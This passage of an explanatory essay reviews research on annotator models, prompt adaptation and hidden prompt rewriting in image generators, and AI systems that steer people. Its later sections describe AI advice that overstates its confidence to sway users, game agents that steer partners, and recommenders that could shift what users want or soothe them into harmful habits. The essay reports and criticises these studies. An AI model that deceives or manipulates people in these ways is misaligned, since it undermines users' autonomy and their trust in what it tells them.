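Some people may simply pursue their goal, while others choose actions that will show a robot what the goal is. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call the first group literal and the second pedagogic. An algorithm has to assume people are one or the other, and Milli and Dragan asked which assumption is safer.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it's allowed. If it isn't, both take the pavement.

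Now suppose the robot thinks at first that the grass is as likely to be allowed as not, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes a literal person should lower the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3:

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

When a person stays off the grass, a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic, or acting to teach it, concludes that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If the person was literal, and not trying to teach, the robot is certain of something that may be false. Mistaking a pedagogic person for a literal one only leaves the robot less certain than it could have been.

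Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same goal. Writing U(person, robot) for how well a pair does, and naming each robot after the kind of person it expects:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is defined as the best partner for the type of person it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The worst combination is therefore a literal person with a robot that assumes a pedagogic one.

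They then tested the two robots on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people crossed grids of coloured tiles. Some colours lost them points, and the robot had to work out which. Half the participants knew that a learner would watch their route. The robot that expected teaching did worse than the other robot with people who weren't trying to teach, as expected from the proof. But it also did slightly worse with those who were, though not significantly. This may be partly because people taught in different ways, and the literal model described 30% of those trying to teach better than the pedagogic model did.

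Giving the robot a more accurate model of how people teach made no difference. Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want. Similarly, the formula predicted the labels from people trained on partial return well, but it couldn't distinguish a reward function that sends the vehicle to the goal from one that keeps it driving forever.

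These results suggest caution about assuming that training has worked. If some annotators have gone back to choosing naturally, an algorithm that assumes they are using the formula they were taught is in much the same position as the robot that assumes it has a teacher. Milli and Dragan suggest designing robots that are easier to teach, since people can adapt more readily to a simple learner.

### When it makes sense to train the annotators

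Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give two main reasons for changing people instead of the formula. No formula will completely capture how people differ, so some mismatch will always remain. Even a perfect description of how people choose might also be hard to use. Partial return is simple, whereas an algorithm that assumes regret has to recompute the best possible behaviour each time it changes its guess at the reward function.

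They also suggest collecting two sets of labels, one for each formula. Labels based on partial return would show that winning the lottery is better than losing, and labels based on regret would show that buying a ticket is a bad idea.

However, their own figures suggest that changing the formula often raises agreement more than training people does. In the training experiment, the control group's answers agreed with partial return 53.7% of the time. Switching to regret raised agreement to 68.8% without any training, and training people on regret added only another 6.6 percentage points. In the new game, switching raised agreement from 60.0% to 72.9%, and training added nothing.

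Other researchers have adopted regret or looked for a compromise between regret and partial return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes simulated annotators that don't follow partial return, because partial return doesn't match human judgements. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise formula, on the grounds that regret assumes people know a great deal about how the task works. To judge how far a move falls short of the best one, a person needs some idea of what the best one is.

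The method has had little use for language models so far. Annotators usually compare two complete replies to the same prompt, and developers treat each reply as the end of the task. The best total still to come is therefore zero for both replies, and all three formulas give the same prediction, so training annotators to follow one of them would change nothing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to matter more for longer tasks, but as far as they know, few developers train on preferences between whole conversations.

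The formulas do differ if the conversation continues. A chatbot that answers a vague request with a clarifying question hasn't yet helped the user, but it may give a much better answer on the next turn. Annotators who look ahead will prefer the question. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people judge unfinished reasoning by where it seems to be heading.

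Knox and colleagues point out that the standard method learns rewards from replies within conversations but ignores everything after the next reply. This shortcut is arbitrary if annotators judge replies by partial return, but it makes sense if they judge by regret, because their judgement of a reply already takes the rest of the conversation into account. Asking annotators which reply has better immediate outcomes would remove that foresight from their labels, and the chatbot might learn to guess what users want instead of asking them.

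Training annotators to calculate a score, as in the delivery game, would be difficult because nobody can say how many points a conversation has earned by its third turn, or what the best possible ending would be worth. Developers could easily reword the question, but rewording had the weakest effect of the three methods, and one version moved people towards a formula other than the intended one.

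## Image generators: users who adapt their prompts and software that rewrites them

Most people who use an image generator learn by trial and error. They type a prompt, look at the picture and change the wording. Some generators also have a language model rewrite the prompt first, often without the user seeing it. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of both kinds of change in OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Newer models have long overtaken both generators, so the results are partly out of date.

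### Ten tries at the same picture

In December 2023, 1,893 people each tried to reproduce one of 15 target images, such as a photo of a masked woman holding a basket of groceries. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with OpenAI's usual prompt rewriting by GPT-4. They did not tell participants that software might change their prompts. Participants had 25 minutes and had to make at least ten attempts. The models kept no memory of earlier attempts, so every prompt had to describe the whole picture. Everyone earned $4, and the most successful fifth earned another $8.

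To score the attempts, the researchers used CLIP, a neural network that turns an image into a long list of numbers. Images with similar content and appearance get similar lists. If a and b are the lists for the target and the attempt, then:

similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when each is drawn as an arrow, and it equals 1 when the arrows point the same way. Because the same prompt produces a different picture each time, the researchers generated ten pictures from each prompt and averaged the scores.

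People using DALL-E 3 without its usual prompt rewriting scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a fairly small gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups' prompts, so the extra length was probably description rather than padding.

To find out how much of the gain came from the prompts, the researchers ran each group's prompts through the other group's model.

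| Prompts from users of | Pictures from | Similarity compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | – |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (p = 0.56) |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |

The people who wrote the DALL-E 2 prompts had never used DALL-E 3, so the 0.0084 gain from running their prompts on it came from the model alone. This was 51% of the total gain. The rest came from people changing their prompts to suit the newer model. The prompts written for DALL-E 3 did no better than the old ones on DALL-E 2, apparently because it could not use the extra description.

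The even split is approximate. In the appendix to an earlier version with the same title, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) report that the users' share was 45% with a different measure of similarity, and 56% after they adjusted the original scores for each target's difficulty and the number of attempts.

### When a better model calls for more effort

The researchers also describe the user's decision with a formula. Capacity is how well the model turns prompts into pictures, skill is how well the person writes prompts, and effort is the work they put in:

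quality = 1 − exp(−capacity × skill × effort)

Quality approaches 1, a perfect copy, but each additional unit of effort adds less than the one before. Effort also has a cost, so a sensible user stops when a little more would cost more than it adds. That point is:

best effort = ln(capacity × skill / cost) / (capacity × skill)

At that level of effort, quality is 1 − cost / (capacity × skill). The table shows what happens when capacity rises from 0.3 to 0.5 for someone with a skill of 1, first with a high cost and then with a low one.

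| | Cost of effort 0.2 | Cost of effort 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Best effort, old model | 1.35 | 9.03 |
| Best effort, new model | 1.83 | 6.44 |
| Quality, old model | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Quality, new model with old effort | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Quality, new model with best effort | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Model's part of the gain | +0.16 | +0.06 |
| User's part of the gain | +0.11 | −0.03 |

When writing good prompts is hard, a better model makes it worth trying harder, and the user's extra effort adds 0.11 to the 0.16 that comes from the model. If it is easy, the user was already getting nearly perfect pictures from the old model and can put in less effort with the new one. The picture is then slightly worse than the new model could produce, but the user is still better off than before.

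The best level of effort rises with capacity only while capacity times skill is below e (about 2.7) times the cost of effort. The 2025 version of the paper omits this condition and says that a better model encourages more effort. But both versions assume that the cost is close to zero, and in that range the formula predicts that a better model reduces effort. The participants wrote longer prompts for the better model, so the cost may have been higher than the researchers assumed, or the formula may leave out something important.

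The same problem affects Jahani and colleagues' claim that adapting to a new model should widen the gap between skilled and unskilled users. The proof holds only when capacity times skill is more than about 7.4 times the cost. Above that threshold, every user's part of the gain is negative, and the gap widens only because skilled users lose less. In the experiment, the gap did not widen significantly.

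Jahani and colleagues present the formula as an illustration rather than a literal description of the task. The formula still gives a reason not to apply the 2023 split to today's generators. If a model can produce a near-perfect copy from a rough description, users have little to add.

### What hidden rewriting cost

People who used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts scored only 0.0069 higher than people using DALL-E 2. The hidden rewriting reduced DALL-E 3's advantage by 58% (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). Prompts written for DALL-E 2 gained slightly more, 0.0084, when the researchers reran them on DALL-E 3. So after ten attempts with the rewriter, people did no better than if they had kept using DALL-E 2 and someone had rerun their prompts on DALL-E 3.

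The 58% figure may understate the harm done by rewriting, because it compares heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting rather than with none. OpenAI offered no way to turn rewriting off at the time, so Jahani and colleagues put a hidden instruction in front of the other DALL-E 3 group's prompts, telling GPT-4 "DO NOT add any detail; just use it AS IS". They report that GPT-4 still changed 59% of those prompts, although the changes were generally smaller.

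The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added details or subtly changed the meaning. GPT-4 misread what the participants meant. It rewrote their prompts to make the descriptions richer, but they wanted a copy of one particular picture, which GPT-4 had never received.

One participant asked for a stock photo of a woman with a basket of groceries during the pandemic, and insisted on black gloves. The prompt didn't mention her hair, but any image generator has to give it some colour, so software that rewrites the prompt does little harm by choosing one. Adding a crowd of shoppers behind her, or changing "black gloves" to "protective gloves", would do more harm.

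Rewriting may also have made it harder for users to learn which prompts worked. If someone changes "basket" to "red plastic basket" and GPT-4 also rewrites the rest of the prompt, the user can't tell which change gave the next picture a different background. The researchers could test this by running that group's original prompts on DALL-E 3 with rewriting suppressed. If those prompts did as well as the other DALL-E 3 group's, the damage came only from GPT-4's changes to the prompts they submitted. If they did worse, rewriting had also kept people from learning what worked.

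### When rewriting might help

A prompt rewriter should do less harm when the user has no exact picture in mind. Jahani and colleagues tested this in mid-2025 by asking 1,857 people to design logos with the same three systems. One brief described a family-owned craft brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley on its beer labels. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI language model, picked which of two logos better suited the brief. The researchers turned nearly 21 million of these choices into scores, using the same kind of formula that turns preference labels into rewards.

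DALL-E 3's logos scored 0.81 higher than DALL-E 2's, enough to win about 69% of comparisons. This time 93% of the gain came from the model. People again wrote prompts about 25% longer for DALL-E 3, but their changes accounted for only the remaining 7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Rewriting increased DALL-E 3's lead by 3.2%, with a confidence interval from −5.6% to 12.1%.

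According to the paper's abstract, rewriting can "modestly improve performance" when it suits the task, but the interval is too wide to establish any improvement. The logo experiment does suggest that the heavy loss in the copying task was not a general effect of rewriting.

The study is less informative about misreading. GPT-4.1 nano judged whether a logo suited the client's brief, not whether it matched what the participant had imagined. A participant who wanted one plain pine tree might be annoyed to get an ornate mountain scene, even if it scored higher. Human judges would not have settled which logos were better either. The researchers had people compare about 19,000 pairs, and for some briefs their agreement was no better than chance.

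Rewriting could also help with explicit instructions that the generator tends to get wrong. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which introduces an image generator with its own rewriter, describes expanding a request for five apples into a description that lists each apple and its position, so that the generator is less likely to miscount. The rewriter doesn't have to guess how many apples the user wants, but it adds positions the user didn't specify, which might matter to someone who wanted the apples in a bowl.

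### Rewriters since DALL-E 3

Open-source image generators now commonly rewrite prompts, according to *Boogu-Image-0.1*, but many rewriters still produce long prompts with invented details that depart from what the user wanted. *Maestro* (2025), which describes a system that revises prompts over several rounds, notes that the language model may judge a fantastical request illogical and correct it. A person who asks for a fish riding a bicycle could get a fish beside a bicycle. The system checks proposed changes against the user's original intent.

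Other recent systems check the pictures as well. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) points out that a rewritten prompt can read well and still produce a picture with objects floating in the air. After an image is generated from the new prompt, its rewriter looks for such errors, revises the prompt, and checks that a second image fixes them without losing the original request. *Generation Navigator* (2026) also continues after the first picture, arguing that most rewriters work only before generation and so cannot respond to the result.

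These checks compare the result with the prompt, and a prompt rarely contains everything its writer wants. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) tests a rewriter whose unusually careful instructions require it to preserve every object, number, colour and relationship the user specified, and allow it to return the prompt unchanged. A rewriter that followed these instructions perfectly could still add a crowd behind the woman with the groceries, because the prompt doesn't rule one out.

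Showing users the rewritten prompt would help them catch such additions. With DALL-E 3, OpenAI's service returned GPT-4's version to the developer along with the picture, so an app could have displayed it, but the participants in the copying experiment never saw it. The technology news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI used rewriting for safety and moderation, which gave it a reason not to let people switch it off. Such a company could still show the rewritten prompt and let users remove decorative additions, while keeping any changes made for safety.

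People who run an open-source generator on their own computer can generally read a separate rewriter's output or skip the rewriter. That may become harder, because *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* moves the rewriter's improvements into the text encoder, the part of an image generator that converts words into numbers. This leaves no rewritten prompt for anyone to read, approve or correct.

A generator could also let users choose the kind of help they want. Someone designing a birthday card might choose "surprise me", while someone recreating a damaged family photo might choose "follow my words exactly".

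### Words that expired on Midjourney

A new model can also make old prompting habits useless. *Learning to Prompt* (Lin, 2025) studied this on Midjourney, an image generator whose customers used to type their prompts in public chat channels. It followed 500 users who had each written at least 50 prompts for every version from V3 to V6, and compared their last 50 prompts before V4 was released in November 2022 with their first 50 afterwards.

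After V4's release, people less often used terms such as "hyper-realistic", "super-detailed" and "octane render" (a reference to 3D graphics software). V4 produced realistic and detailed pictures by default, so these terms made less difference. People added more names of colours and more photographic terms such as "shutter speed", which V4 followed better than V3 had. The average prompt grew by about three words, from just under twenty.

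About a third of the added words were common ones such as "a" and "the". Lin's example is the V3 prompt "cat, blue shirt, sitting at table, white background", which a V4 user could write as an ordinary phrase. Users seem to have drifted towards the clipped style because the machine recognised it, and to have partly drifted back once the machine could process normal English.

Lin also tried to measure how much of the change in people's pictures came from their prompts. Lin matched 1,000 V3 prompts with 1,000 similar V4 prompts, ran all of them on both versions, and had GPT-4o describe the pictures. Another model converted the descriptions into lists of numbers, which Lin used to measure how far each change moved a picture from the old result towards the new one. Changing only the prompt accounted for 73% of the movement, changing only the model for 20%, and the two together for the remaining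 7%.

These figures can't be compared with the 51% from the copying experiment because they measure how much the pictures changed, not whether they improved. The matched prompts also came from different projects. One might describe a robot in a city and the other a robot in a forest, so their pictures would differ even if nobody had adapted to V4. Matching V3 prompts with other V3 prompts would show how much of the 73% comes from such differences. The sudden change in people's vocabulary is better evidence that they were adapting.

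Midjourney has more than once advised users to change how they write prompts. For V6, released in December 2023, it recommended relearning how to prompt and dropping "junk" words such as "award winning", "4k" and "8k", according to Maginative's *Midjourney V6*. When it began testing V8 in March 2026, it warned that users might need entirely new prompting strategies, The Decoder reports. Users have adapted by sharing notes, including a public spreadsheet of which artists' names each version recognises.

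Not every update has this effect. Midjourney's V8.1 was the default for only about six weeks in the summer of 2026, according to the online guide *AI Image Generation*, but the prompting advice stayed the same for V8.2. Old prompts can also keep working even when better ones are possible. In the copying experiment, prompts written for DALL-E 2 produced better pictures on DALL-E 3 than on DALL-E 2, so people who kept using them would have missed only the further improvement from adapting them.

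People who use an image generator with a hidden rewriter learn what wording works for the rewriter and the image model together, so a change to either may stop their usual wording from working. If the company changes only the rewriter, they will not see a new version number.

### Whether training people is worth it

Teaching people useful prompt wording may seem a waste of time if that wording stops being useful with each major version. A course on V3 prompts in the autumn of 2022 might have taught "octane render" just before people stopped needing it. Improving the model helped everyone at once, including people who would never have taken the course, and accounted for nearly all the gain in the logo task.

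The usual reply is that people can learn how to adapt, and that this skill stays useful after any particular wording stops working. Good evidence shows that people do adapt. Participants in the copying experiment had no training in prompting, but their pictures got closer to the target over ten attempts. On the second similarity measure, Jahani and colleagues found an average improvement of 0.0034 per attempt with DALL-E 2 and 0.0058 with DALL-E 3. Some of the faster progress may be because DALL-E 3 responded better to the same kinds of correction.

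Lin estimated the value of this trial and error by simulating people making landscape pictures. When simulated users had to choose the order of their prompts in advance, they needed 313% more prompts, or about four times as many, to reach the same final prompt. Real users would probably give up or settle for another picture long before that, so the figure is a better measure of how much feedback helps people find one particular prompt than of how much time it saves them in practice.

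Neither study shows that the skill carries over between models. Each participant in the copying experiment used only one model, and the Midjourney study had no newcomers to compare with its experienced users. Experience may not help much. People who said they used generative AI a lot tended to do worse at copying the pictures, though only some of the statistical tests found this, and heavy users may have differed from others in many ways. A better test would give people an hour with one image generator, then compare them with complete beginners on an unfamiliar one. If the skill carries over, the experienced group should improve faster.

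Some of what people learn should stay useful when models change, because it concerns what they want rather than how the model works. "Octane render" was a trick for getting better pictures out of an old version of Midjourney, but every model needs to get a detail like "black gloves" from somewhere. The programmers whose coach taught them to specify what should happen with an empty list also learned something that should last. A course that teaches people to notice what they have left out is more likely to stay useful with the next model than one that teaches keywords like "Octane render".

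People may be able to learn effective prompt wording without a course. Participants in the copying experiment learned enough in 25 minutes to match the gain from the new model, by comparing their prompts with the resulting pictures. Software that changes prompts without telling users makes that comparison less reliable.

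## Systems that choose their actions to steer the person

A prompt rewriter changes what someone has already typed. Other systems act earlier, choosing what to show or do based on how it will affect the person's next action. When a navigation app finds a new route after a driver misses a turn, it is responding to the driver. If it announces the turn unusually early because most drivers miss it, it is predicting what the driver will do and acting to change it. Few drivers would object to that, but an app whose maker earned money by sending drivers past certain shops could use the same method, and drivers might not notice the difference.

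### An invented game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. In a Nash outcome, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. In a Stackelberg outcome, the leader chooses first and correctly predicts how the follower will respond. The leader never does worse than in the Nash outcome, because it could always make its Nash choice. The follower may do better or worse.

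Here is an illustrative example with made-up numbers. Someone exchanges messages with a piece of software, and a scale measures how casual each message is. The software handles messages near 0, a neutral style, best. The person wants to write at 4 but feels awkward using a different style from the software's replies. If the person writes at h and the machine at m, their costs are:

person's cost = (h − 4)² + (h − m)²

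machine's cost = h² + m²

The person does best halfway between 4 and m, at h = 2 + m/2. A machine that takes the person's style as given can only reduce the m² term in its cost, so it picks 0 and the person picks 2. A machine that anticipates the reply substitutes 2 + m/2 for h, so its cost becomes (2 + m/2)² + m². This is lowest at m = −0.8, so the machine writes more stiffly than it otherwise would, to pull the person towards neutral.

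| | Machine's style | Person's style | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither anticipates | 0 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Machine anticipates | −0.8 | 1.6 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| Machine always mirrors the person, m = −h | −0.8 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 1.3 |

By anticipating, the machine lowers its own cost by 0.8 but raises the person's by about 3.5, and the person ends up further from the intended 4. In the last row, the machine commits to a rule instead of a single style. For every step the person takes towards 4, the machine moves an equal step the other way. Once the person works this out, their best reply is to stay close to neutral.

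In all three rows the person makes the best choice available, which makes steering hard to detect. A system that treated choices as evidence of what people want would conclude that this person liked writing at 1.6 or 0.8.

### People against an adapting machine

The AI doesn't always become the leader. In Isa, Wu and colleagues' *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), people moved a mouse to keep a circle as small as possible. The circle's size showed their cost, which also depended on a choice by the AI that they couldn't see. The AI kept adjusting that choice to reduce its own cost, at one of five speeds from not at all to instantly. Thirty people played each version of the game.

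People ended up near the Nash outcome when the AI was slow, but when it was fast they ended up near the Stackelberg outcome with the person as leader, and did better. Isa and colleagues suggest that quick reactions made the AI easier to anticipate. So an AI that only reacts, even quickly, can leave the advantage with the person.

Another 30 people also saw a map of the costs of nearby moves. The map was accurate for that instant but left out how the AI would respond. The participants' choices shifted back towards the Nash outcome, and at the middle speed their costs rose.

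In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) ran three experiments with 20 people in each. In the second, the machine estimated how each person responded to it and used that estimate to choose its best rule. Over repeated rounds, the outcome shifted in the people's favour at the machine's expense, so predicting people's responses doesn't guarantee that the machine gains.

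In the third experiment, the machine tried two slightly different rules for reacting to the person, compared its own cost under each, and moved towards the one with the lower cost. Over ten rounds, this brought people close to the machine's ideal outcome and raised their costs, although they still responded optimally to the costs they saw. The machine had no information about people's costs and did not estimate them. By the end, its own costs were statistically indistinguishable from the lowest possible, though a test with 20 people could have missed a modest difference.

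### Influencing a partner in the kitchen

These games assume that people respond well. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) wanted to influence partners who play badly. They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Their program learned from recordings of people playing with each other, so it did not have to experiment on people during training.

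In one task, soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. The program learned to leave a plate on the counter beside its partner. In one game, the partner then dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the 25 recorded games had influenced a partner this way. The program had combined incidents in which one player put down a plate with separate incidents in which another player picked up a plate that happened to be nearby.

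In another task, soup made only of tomatoes earned double. A second version of the program estimated its partner's strategy from recent moves. This version stood between the partner and the onions until the partner headed for the tomatoes, and then went back to its own work.

Ten people played with each program, for 30 games per condition. The program that modelled its partner's strategy outscored the others. When the researchers replaced the person with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, all the programs scored about the same, which is good evidence that the advantage came from changing people's behaviour. Scores also rose between the first and last 100 steps of a game, but that is weaker evidence, because soup takes time to cook and none is ready at the start.

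Each test ended when the game did, so it's unclear what the partners learned. Some may have worked out that tomatoes were worth more, while others may have learned only that the other player kept getting in the way, and would go back to onions with a new partner. Hong and colleagues call this kind of influence "a double-edged sword", because a program with the wrong objective could steer people towards worse play.

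### Advice that overstates its confidence

A system can also steer people by changing how sure it appears. In Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou's *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), people answered questions such as which period a painting came from or whether an online comment was sarcastic. They moved a slider between two answers to show how confident they were, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then change their response. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time.

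People changed their response only about half the time. The researchers trained one model to predict whether someone would move the slider and another to predict how far. They then looked for the way of displaying confidence that would lead these modelled people to the best final answers. Written in terms of the odds that the advice is right, their formula is:

displayed odds = (honest odds)^α × e^β

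If α and β are both 1 and the AI's actual confidence in its advice is 60%, the odds are 1.5 to 1. The formula multiplies those odds by about 2.7, so the person sees a confidence of about 80%. The fitted formula also made the advice look more confident, but it never changed which answer the AI recommended.

The researchers tested this on 50 new people per task, randomly assigned to honest or altered confidence. Altered confidence improved accuracy in most of the four tasks. In a repeat with British participants on two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher overall with altered confidence. The gain was 8.5 points for paintings, where the advice was right 90% of the time, and 1.7 points for identifying cities, where it was right 87% of the time. Gains were smaller where the advice was less accurate. This is expected because overstated confidence also makes bad advice more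 persuasive.

Participants earned more for being confident and right, so the alteration generally served their interests, but it also deceived them. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the AI can mislead its users and say the method is unsuitable for practical use. They also assumed that people would keep responding the same way. Regular users might notice that advice marked as nearly certain is often wrong and start to discount all of it.

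### Choosing when to help

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, left the advice alone and varied how much of it people saw. In this Harvard-led study, participants chose exercise plans for fictional people. For each decision, the software could show a recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, offer help on request, or give no help. It first gave 142 people these kinds of help at random. An algorithm then used the results to learn which kind earned the most reward in each situation:

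reward = (1 − λ) · accuracy now + λ · later accuracy without help

A λ of 0 rewards correct decisions now, and a λ of 1 rewards learning. The algorithm also used the person's skill so far, the AI's uncertainty, and the person's "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard.

The researchers tested the result in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, people helped by the accuracy version made better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports that people with a high need for cognition in the first experiment got 75% of decisions right with the software, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI alone.

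The accuracy version tended to withhold help when the AI was wrong, which probably explains some of this gain. The AI was simulated, and the researchers had made it wrong on six of the 21 questions. In a real system, the mistaken recommendations aren't known in advance, so the system would have to rely on its own uncertainty to decide when to withhold help. The gain would be smaller if the system were often confident and wrong.

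Learning was harder to improve. The learning version taught people significantly more than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition. Even in that group, it did not teach significantly more than always showing a recommendation and explanation. Buçinca and colleagues point out that designers know of very few kinds of AI help that teach people anything. Rewarding software for what people can later do alone, as the drone-racing coach's designers did, works only if at least one of the actions available to the software teaches them.

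### Testing on simulated people

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, combine decisions about when to consult people with decisions about what to show them. They call people impressionable if their answers depend on how the AI's advice is presented. For each case, their system decides whether to ask a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the AI's. It tries to minimise:

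total loss = error in the final answer + cost of asking the person, if it asks

The system learns how answers vary with what people see. If a specialist's time later becomes more expensive, the system can recalculate its choices without retraining.

Two of the three experiments rely partly on simulated people. In one, the researchers used Vodrahalli and colleagues' two-stage model to generate responses to the painting and sarcasm questions. The table gives the sarcasm results when there was no penalty for asking the person.

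| Method | Accuracy | How often it asked the person |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask, showing honest confidence | 72.2% | 100% |
| Always ask, showing altered confidence | 73.3% | 100% |
| Use the AI's answer alone | 77.6% | 0% |
| New system, better of two versions | 80.6% | 9.9% |

Altering the confidence added only about one point. The new system gained much more, but mainly by leaving the simulated person out. Similarly, in an experiment on house prices, the new system reduced the average error from 13.4% to 10.5% but asked people to revise their estimates in only 2.8% of cases.

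The remaining experiment used recorded judgements by real radiologists. When consulting them was free, the system scored 0.025 higher than the best fixed policy on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a modest gain, and the test set contained only 65 X-rays.

A simulated person of this kind can't notice inflated confidence or learn to ignore it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how realistic the simulations are. They also warn that their method could manipulate people's judgement or make them rely on AI too much, and call for transparency, auditing and safeguards against misuse.

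### Russell's argument about clicks

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system rewarded for clicks can gain by changing what people want. What people see affects what they later like, and some people's clicks are easier to predict than others'. If the system earns more reward from predictable users, it gains by making users more predictable. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the system might push people towards extremes without anyone intending it.

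*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the incentive with a man called Bob. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then earns 100 points for each further theory it shows him, which puts its total above zero by the third.

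They prove a more general result for a simplified case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after switching to the second. A system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the switch if its average reward afterward would be higher than the best it could earn without it.

Planning ahead can also protect people. Clickbait attracts clicks now but makes users trust later recommendations less. In another of the paper's examples, a system that considers only the next click always shows clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. Carroll and colleagues say this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons. So the effect of Russell's incentive depends on whether harming users eventually reduces their clicks.

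*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) argues that a recommender may manipulate people's opinions to increase long-term engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers estimate how a recommender would change its users before releasing it, and penalise undesirable changes. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reported that the 2022 study "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate" users. But the study used simulated users, so it shows what such a system could learn to do rather than what any company's system has done.

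Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment supports part of the argument with real people, since a machine that monitored only its own performance led them to act in the way that let it perform best. But the experiment did not test Russell's claim that a system could change what people aim for, because the researchers had told people what to aim for and the machine changed only how they pursued it.

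Evidence that heavy users of a platform had become more extreme would not settle whether its recommender had steered them. People already moving in that direction would get more extreme material from a recommender that simply followed their tastes, and friends and newspapers also influence them. Whether extreme views make clicks more predictable is a separate factual question. A better test would randomly assign users to recommenders that plan a short or a long way ahead, then measure the users' opinions outside the platform for several months.

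### When the system changes what people want

If such a test found that a recommender had changed people's tastes and that they now enjoyed what it showed them, it still wouldn't be obvious whether the recommender had served them badly. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. The assistant understands both instructions but can't follow both.

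Now suppose the assistant was trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction and learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her earlier self.

In the first section's formula, a coach tries to help the model recognise y, what the person meant. A system that can change y can also succeed by making the person want what it already provides. Asking people afterwards whether they got what they wanted won't reveal this.

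Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and find difficulties with all of them.

| Whose judgement counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The person they would have become without the system | Gives no credit for helping people develop further |
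| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Still permits quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version, each of which must be at least as well off as without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

A system that ignores later preferences, as in the third row, can still change them, although it seems to have no reason to and so looks like the safest of the rows. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that acted only on his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet, and then keep him at it while he was miserable.

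The last row permits some influence if no version of the person would be worse off by their own standards. A language tutor might meet this condition if learners were glad of the lessons both before and after taking them. In Bob's case, his original self rejects every conspiracy theory, so the system can only leave him alone. For many products, it's also unclear what doing nothing would mean. A video site has to put something on its front page, and even listing videos by date will influence what people watch.

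Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

### Help or manipulation

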